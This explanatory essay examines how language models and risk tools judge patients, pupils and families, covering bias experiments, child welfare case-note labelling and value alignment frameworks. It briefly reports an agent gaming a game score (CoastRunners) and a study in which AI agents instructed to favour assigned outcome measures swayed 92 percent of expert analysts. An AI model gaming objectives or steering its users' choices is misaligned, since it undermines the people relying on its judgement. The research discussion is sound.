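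Researchers asked people and language models to consider two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B drank heavily, smoked or took drugs, and Patient A did nothing comparable. They were asked whether B was responsible for the habit, for the disease and for missing out on the kidney, and then who should get it. People and models gave almost the same average rating for B's responsibility for the habit, 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But people gave the kidney to A 67.6 percent of the time, while models did so in 24.7 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 9.4 percent with it. Models mostly chose to decide at random.

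Hosseini and colleagues examined written reasoning from models that rated B highly responsible and still chose a lottery. In most of it, the model acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The researchers don't treat the human answers as correct, since there is no consensus that patients should lose priority because of how they lived.

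The point that a model's judgement of blame doesn't show what it will recommend applies fairly well to children, so a school or agency has to test each step. GPT-4o's results for girls support this, with no racial gap in presumed guilt but a clear one in suspensions.

It is much less safe to expect the models to be lenient. The kidney cases offered a lottery, which treats two patients with equal need alike. A nine-year-old who hit a classmate isn't competing with anyone for a place on the school trip, and tossing a coin over whether he goes would be absurd. The school also owes the classmate some response. Castleman and Korolova offered the models only suspension and detention, so a model could not reject both. The kidney patients were not children, and that study didn't vary their race.

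The models also held patients much less responsible when the patients hadn't known about the health risk and couldn't easily have found out, while people's answers hardly changed. If models judged children's behaviour the same way, they might be gentler than some adults with a five-year-old who didn't understand that a push could injure someone. That needs its own test, and a model may not recognise what a five-year-old can understand unless the teacher explains it.

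The researchers also tried a case in which smoking hadn't caused the patient's hip disease but would complicate recovery from surgery. Most models still preferred a lottery. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku always chose at random in the kidney and lung cases but favoured the non-smoker in 85 percent of the hip cases. The prediction about recovery apparently affected its choice, although blame had not. Only a few models reacted like this, but the result is a warning for schools that a model that won't exclude a boy because he deserves it might still do so because he is likely to hit someone again.

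### Invented children and real decisions

All the children in these experiments are fictional. This lets a researcher change one word and keep everything else the same, but it also limits what a school can learn from the answers.

Adamczyk and colleagues allowed the models only a single letter as an answer, whereas a teacher can add details, reject the first suggestion or ask for something milder. The experiments don't show how much of any bias in a tool's first draft reaches the child, because the teacher may correct it, ignore it or make it worse. Allegheny's caseworkers departed from their tool's recommendations often enough to change its racial effects, but teachers may not do the same.

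The experiments on discipline also don't compare the software with the same teachers working without it. Black pupils in American schools already face higher suspension rates than White pupils, so even a biased tool could be an improvement in some schools.

Equal treatment is also a low standard. Tests with paired names can show that a model treats like cases differently, but not whether it treats either girl as she deserves. A model that suspended every girl for talking back would get a perfect bias score of zero.

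Some evidence suggests that models behave differently on real cases than on simplified ones. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions about housing for homeless people in St. Louis. In ten simplified comparisons between households, the models' choices broadly resembled those of ordinary people. When models ranked real households from their answers to official questionnaires, the rankings changed from one run to the next, so a family's place in the queue would have depended partly on which run the agency used. The rankings also differed between models and disagreed with the scoring systems in use.

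Schools could run a better test without letting software decide any punishments. They could take real incident reports, remove identifying details, and have the tool respond to each one under many different names. Experienced teachers who couldn't see the names would then rate how harsh each response was. If the tool passed, a district could offer it to randomly chosen teachers and compare what happened to their pupils and to other teachers' pupils. That would measure the combined judgement of teacher and tool, which is what affects the child.

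### Reading real case notes

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency to test a language model on real records. The agency feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Most of the families had a service plan with tasks, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers tested whether the model could recognise work towards those tasks in caseworkers' notes, which is a narrower task than judging anyone.

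The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, so they did not have to send the notes to a company's servers. For each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases, the model wrote a summary and then answered yes or no to whether the note indicated progress or work on a given task. One of the researchers also read all the notes and took doubtful ones to two colleagues at the agency.

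The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80 percent of notes, for a kappa of 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In cases lasting roughly eight months to a year, they agreed on 73 percent, and kappa was 0.40. In the longest cases, kappa was slightly higher, at 0.47.

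Most of the decline came from false positives. The model wrongly marked 27 percent of the irrelevant notes as relevant in the shortest cases and 47 percent in the eight-to-twelve-month cases. If a task mentioned "safety" or "support", the model tended to accept any note on the subject. It also credited a task to the wrong person because the researchers had removed people's names. An agency that relied on these labels might believe a father was working on his anger when the note was about somebody else.

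The model missed 13 to 15 percent of the relevant notes. In one, a mother whose plan included mental health treatment was in hospital, but the note used the hospital's abbreviation and the name of a legal form. A caseworker would have understood both. The mother could see the error as an accusation that she hadn't done what she promised.

A larger model would probably interpret more abbreviations correctly, and a better prompt could reduce the false positives. Some of the disagreement would remain, because staff themselves weren't sure what counted as progress. One plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating herself. A manager might not count that as progress on the plan, but the agency's staff also recognised that such help builds trust with families. Plans also become outdated during long cases. A parent placed under house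 arrest, for example, can't make progress on a task that involves visiting the child, so a lack of progress in the notes may reveal nothing about the parent's effort.

### Language models that build risk models

A language model can also influence decisions about families without reading anything about them, if an analyst has it write the software that produces the scores. Zhang and Coston tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic would deal with decision dependency, the problem that past investigations have changed the outcomes in the records. The task was to use artificial records resembling Allegheny County's to estimate the risk of another referral if the agency screened a child out.

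The experiment tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, with 30 requests to each model for each version of the instructions. The table gives the share of child welfare responses in which the code estimated the right quantity.

| What the analyst added to the request | First six models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 23% |
| A plain description of how screening affects outcomes and how the agency will use the predictions | 51% | 100% |
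| The exact target, the assumption and the method | 99% | 100% |

The newer models got the code right in 34 of 150 responses (23 percent). Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 24 of these, out of its 30 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 for 7. The newer models had the statistical knowledge, since they used it when given a plain description of the setting. Analysts who don't understand the problem are more likely to leave that description out, and they most need the model to raise the issue.

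In 86 of the newer models' 150 unguided responses (57 percent), the text accompanying the code mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code still used all the records. In 63 of those responses, the text also included a warning that the code didn't estimate the risk without an investigation. This warning is useful to anyone who reads it, but the agency installs the code, not the accompanying text, so a caseworker who later sees a score of 4 on the screen won't see the warning.

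The researchers assessed the code without running it and had another language model do most of the marking. In the main check, that model's verdicts on the code matched one researcher's for 104 of 105 responses from the newer models, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the results.

Even with correct code, someone must still choose which outcome to predict. Zhang and Coston set it in advance as another referral within six months, but in ordinary use the analyst and the language model would have to choose it together. They cite an experiment by Anthropic in which researchers instructed AI agents to favour randomly assigned outcome measures, and 92 percent of the expert analysts working with them picked the measure their agent favoured. If analysts at a child welfare agency are as easily influenced, a language model could determine whether the agency's scores predict placement, another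 referral or injury to a child.

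## What this implies for value alignment when vulnerable people are judged

An analyst who chooses which outcome a risk model predicts also chooses the model's aim. Alignment researchers study how such aims go wrong, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats unfair algorithms and the safety of far more advanced AI as parts of one problem. Systems that judge families have four faults that alignment researchers would recognise. Their objective is a proxy for the real aim, their training data comes from the institution they assist, their overseers can't see most of their mistakes, and the people they judge had little say in the systems' values.

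### The four faults as alignment problems

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles collecting points, without ever finishing the race. A county that wants fewer children harmed but trains a model to predict placement makes a milder version of this mistake. Placement partly tracks harm, and the model only ranks families, so the damage depends on what caseworkers do with the ranking.

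Training a model on the agency's own past records creates the problem described in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023). Developers often want to know what people think or value, but their data record only what people did. A model trained on radiologists' diagnoses, for example, learns the mistakes they make when tired along with their expertise, and errors may be up to 25 percent more common at the end of a shift. Similarly, baseball umpires call strikes in a rough oval, although the rule book defines a rectangle. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, and more data would only help it reproduce the oval more precisely. In the same way, more placement records would help a model predict what courts do, including their mistakes.

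Hurried choices may be especially misleading about what people value. An audit of Facebook cited by Kleinberg and colleagues found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated interest in them would justify. It found no such pattern in suggestions of new friends, which people consider more slowly. An agency could apply this idea by asking experienced caseworkers to reassess a few hundred old referrals without time pressure. Developers could then use the differences between the new and original decisions to correct a model trained on thousands of ordinary decisions. This would bring the model closer to the agency's considered judgement, but a mother might still disagree with that judgement.

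Human oversight fails when the overseer and the system depend on the same information. Allegheny's caseworkers compensated for false zeros in their tool's data because they could look up the real records. If nobody reported a child's injuries, the score will leave them out and the caseworker will miss them too.

Agencies have mostly set the threshold for investigation without involving the parents and children it affects. Even a model that did exactly what its agency wanted could therefore be badly aligned with the families.

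### Whose values a system should follow

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. Applied to a hotline, they come apart quickly.

| The system follows | What this could mean at a hotline |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Predict placement, because the county asked for that |
| Intentions | Look for danger to children, because the county meant that |
| Revealed preferences | Copy what caseworkers and courts have done |
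| Informed preferences | Do what they would have done with full information and sound reasoning |
| Interests | Do what is best for the people involved |
| Values | Do what is right by some moral standard |

Gabriel thinks past behaviour should carry little weight in value alignment, partly because people adapt to hardship. Someone who has had few opportunities may come to expect very little. A mother who has learned that asking for help brings an investigation may say she needs nothing, and a system that learned from her answer would offer her less help.

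Interests are a better guide when only one person is affected, but they don't settle a conflict between the girl and her mother. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles, which can include rights and justice, and then asks who may choose them. The choice needs a fair procedure because, even if we found the true moral theory, reasonable people would still reject it, and imposing it on them would be a form of domination.

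One possible way to choose principles for these systems is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people decide without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be the hungry seven-year-old, her mother or a wrongly accused neighbour would probably want a caseworker to check on the girl and a way to correct a false record. It is harder to say how many needless visits they would accept to find one child in danger.

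Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, ask how a language model could reflect disagreement. They define three forms of pluralism, which would give a teacher very different answers about a playground fight:

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable responses, such as a talk with both children, an apology or a detention.
- A steerable model answers from a perspective the user specifies, such as the school's written policy.
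- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

The distributional form suits opinion research but would be absurd for deciding a child's punishment, because if 30 percent of teachers would suspend him, the model would suspend him on 30 percent of runs. A steerable model could be consistent, but the school would have to check that it follows the policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well their decision process matched an organisation's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may change its answer when given a perspective without representing that perspective faithfully. The Overton form fits the teacher's question best, provided someone has decided which responses are reasonable.

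Sorensen and colleagues also describe "jury" tests, which rate each response from several people's points of view and combine the ratings with a formula:

w = [(1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is one person's rating, n is the number of people, and α sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the person with the lowest rating. At α = 0 the result is the plain average. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest rating. Some invented ratings out of 10 show why the choice of α matters.

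| Response to the teacher's call | Girl | Mother | Caseworker | Result, α = 0 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate today | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Bring food today, visit next week | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The agency investigates under the plain average but brings food when α = 2. The formula makes the trade-off visible, but someone has to choose α and the jury. The formula also assumes that the girl's 9 and the mother's 1 are on the same scale, which nobody can check. Sorensen and colleagues deliberately leave open whom a system should be aligned with.

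### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole category of systems. By predictive optimisation they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples in 387 documents and tested eight, including the AFST, against seven objections:

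- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded target differs from what people care about.
- The training data differ from the cases the system will meet.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Performance differs between groups in ways that technical fixes can't cure.
- Letting people contest decisions properly uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour in response to the system.

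Wang and colleagues report concrete evidence of six of these faults in the AFST, and partial evidence that its outcomes are too hard to predict. They cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about changes in behaviour, which is that families who feel watched may withdraw from people who could help them. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms".

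However, finding a fault doesn't show how much harm it does. For example, the evidence that the AFST performs unequally comes from the simulation in which the tool acted without caseworkers.

The best reply is that people have many of the same faults. A caseworker without a score can't observe harm directly either, and calibration conflicts with equal error rates in any method of judging risk. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, biased and arbitrary. The fall in injuries in Larimer County and the narrower racial gaps in Allegheny County, though uncertain, suggest that a score can sometimes improve on human judgement.

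Removing a model may also bring back crude rules. Liu and colleagues describe research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing vouchers, where priority categories partly reflected old ideas about the "deserving poor". Such a rule can contain a harsher judgement about who deserves help than a risk score does.

This reply counters the case for a blanket ban, but it doesn't justify any particular tool. A model repeats a mistake in every similar case, whereas colleagues who disagree may catch some of theirs. Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would have the same faults or cause other serious harms. To meet that test, a county must compare its tool with other alternatives as well as its own past practice.

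One alternative is a short list of public priorities. In the early COVID-19 vaccine rollout, American health workers went near the front of the queue because they were at risk and because, in Wang and colleagues' view, they deserved it for their bravery. People could understand and debate that rule. An agency could similarly promise a visit within a day to any baby with a reported bruise. Kentucky's checklist shows that clear criteria can also fail children, so this rule would need the same testing as a model.

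### Why a more accurate ranking can widen inequality

*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) shows that making a model's ranking more accurate could widen the relative gap between two groups when help is scarce. This could happen even if a county's model had a perfect target and clean records.

In their model, each family has a level of need Z, and the agency sees only a score:

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

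Here ε is random noise, and ρ runs from 0, where the score is pure noise, to 1, where it ranks families perfectly. Need follows a bell curve in both groups, but group A's average is higher by Δ. The agency helps every family whose score is above a cut-off t. If D is group A's chance of help divided by group B's, then for high cut-offs

ln D ≈ t × ρ × Δ + a constant

A bell curve thins out so fast at its edge that a small shift in the curve causes a large proportional change in the number of cases there. Noise in the score hides part of the shift, and a more accurate score reveals it. The table applies the model to 10,000 families in each group, with Δ = 0.5.

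| Share of families the agency can help | Helped with a rough score (ρ = 0.4), A and B | Helped with a sharper score (ρ = 0.8), A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,398 and 4,602 | 5,793 and 4,207 |
| 5% | 602 and 398 | 698 and 302 |
| 1% | 126 and 74 | 149 and 51 |

The sharper score raises the ratio between the groups from about 1.2 to 1.4 when there is help for half the families, and from 1.7 to about 3 when there is help for 1 percent.

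The wider gap may be fair, because group A needs more help in this example and the more accurate score identifies more of the neediest families. It is unfair if the difference in scores comes from something like heavier policing. If the agency is using the scores to choose whom to investigate, group A also bears the burden of the extra investigations.

Moon and colleagues tested the idea on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency. A language model read the case notes, and each family's score was the share of notes that showed no progress towards the family's goals. Scores averaged 0.443 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for the rest. The highest-scoring 5 percent would have included 9.1 percent of the inner-city families and 3.2 percent of the others. The gap shrank when the researchers added random noise to the scores, but this is weak evidence because enough noise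 makes any ranking random. The top 5 percent also contains only about 29 families.

Moon and Guha show that when a queue is strictly ranked, the ratio between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. If each group has a guaranteed share of the places, the ratio stays the same while places are scarce. Strict ranking also makes a family's chance of getting a place depend on who else needs help. When ten more families join a higher band, families at the cut-off lose places even though nothing about them has changed.

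Moon and colleagues suggest putting families with similar scores into broad bands and drawing lots within each. That could be a fair way to allocate places on a parenting programme, but it would be a terrible way to choose which of two hungry children to visit. In that case, the agency needs more investigators so that it can visit both.

### What each remedy would fix

A model that predicted injuries treated in hospital would be closer to its real aim and depend less on the agency's own decisions. It would still be a poor guide to neglect, and past investigations would still have affected the outcomes. Adding more recorded outcomes may not help because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, balancing several goals does not solve the problem when the data contain no measure of the one that matters.

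An agency could use scores only to offer voluntary help. Wang and colleagues ask for less justification when a system hands out opportunities than when it imposes burdens. Wrong scores also do less harm when families can refuse the offer, but the families at highest risk may not benefit most. Suppose a programme cuts the chance of harm from 30 to 27 percent in one group and from 15 to 7 percent in another. A hundred places would prevent 3 cases in the first group or 8 in the second, yet ranking families by risk would give every place to the first group. The agency would still need some way to decide which allegations to investigate.

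**Abstaining on uncertain cases.** If a model's plausible range for a family runs from 8 to 30 percent and the high-risk label starts at 20, the screen could show no label. The caseworker would then know that the records aren't enough to classify the family, which helps with oversight. Withholding the label wouldn't catch errors when the range is narrow but wrong, as the AFST's could be when its data feed returned zeros. It also wouldn't reveal a bad target, because a model can predict placement within a narrow range and still be a poor guide to harm.

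Tests with paired names can expose bias to an overseer, but not a wrong standard applied to every child. They are also useless for a risk model that doesn't use names. An auditor can instead change one record at a time, as the ACLU did with behavioural health services.

If an agency reports outcomes to its caseworkers, they can find out which of their overrides of the model were mistakes. But if the reports list only placements, caseworkers will learn to predict court decisions, as the model did from its training data. The agency would also have to follow up a sample of the families it screens out.

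**A right to contest** lets parents correct errors that staff can't see. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch welfare fraud scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents and the government eventually resigned. They argue that proper appeals would use up much of the time a system saves. In Allegheny County, the extra work may be manageable. If a fifth of the roughly 2,800 families a year under the high-risk default contested their records, and each case took five hours, the county would need fewer than two full-time staff to handle them. However, appealing a wrong entry doesn't change what the system predicts or the threshold it uses.

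Giving families a say in design is the only remedy here that directly addresses who chose the values. A panel of parents, former foster children and caseworkers could set the threshold by deciding how many needless visits are worth making to find one child in danger. The panel couldn't make the model's estimates more accurate, though, and young children would still need someone to speak for them.

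**One possible rule is that a system may inform people's judgements but never assign blame.** A hotline screening tool could show that about 35 in 100 children with similar records enter foster care, but it couldn't label the family "high risk". A school's language model could set out the policy and prompt staff to find out what happened before a punch, but it couldn't name the guilty child or choose a punishment. Someone who can listen to the child and answer for the decision would still judge who deserves blame. The rule wouldn't make the information accurate or stop it from influencing that person. A list of a boy's past fights can lead a teacher to blame him for a new one even if the list doesn't mention blame, so a school would also have to test what teachers decide after reading it.
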